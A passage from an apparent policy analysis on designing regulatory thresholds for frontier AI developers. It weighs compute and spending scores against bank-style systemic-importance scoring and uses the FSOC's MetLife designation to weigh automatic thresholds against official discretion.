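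Any particular set of weights is hard to justify. Compute is a large part of development spending, so giving compute and spending 20% each counts much of the same activity twice. The banking categories all relate to the damage a failure would cause, but nothing in the AI data establishes how many users equal a given amount of compute. Even the Basel Committee had to cap its score for services that are hard to replace, because a few banks with large payment and custody businesses scored higher than it had intended.

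An AI score would also require data from every large company in the world. If Chinese labs didn't report their spending, everyone else's shares would be too high. A lab that built the most dangerous model but had no customers could get a low score, so a separate score for each concern would be more useful than a general one.

### Predictability and discretion

A training run typically takes two to six months, according to Erben and colleagues, so a threshold that changes without warning can impose duties on a company during a run. They favour continuous review by a regulator with its own technical staff, even though it is less predictable than changes on fixed dates. To limit surprises, they suggest publishing likely future thresholds, based on the growth of training compute, and reserving emergency changes for unexpected breakthroughs.

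Companies may also fear that officials will use discretion to help a favoured firm or punish one that has criticised the government. A numerical threshold reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would contain only about five companies, so raising its $10 billion spending threshold could free a particular company from outside assessment. Commerce would have to consult the public first, as for any regulation under the bill, so the change would at least be visible. A legislature can also favour one company over a competitor by choosing a number that falls between them.

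The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators, used this kind of power in 2014 when it designated the insurer MetLife as important to the whole financial system, which would have brought stricter supervision. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge overturned the decision, partly because the council had departed from its own guidance and not considered the cost to the company. The council had also designated AIG, Prudential and GE Capital, but by October 2018 it had released all three. It released GE Capital after the company had become much smaller, but released AIG and Prudential after a change of government brought in officials more sceptical of such designations.

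The MetLife case suggests that published criteria and a right to appeal can protect a company from arbitrary designation. They don't help much when officials stop using a power they should use, because a company that escapes designation has no reason to sue. An automatic threshold guards against this because it applies whether or not officials want to act. A law can do both, as the EU's does, by covering the largest developers automatically and letting officials add others for stated reasons.
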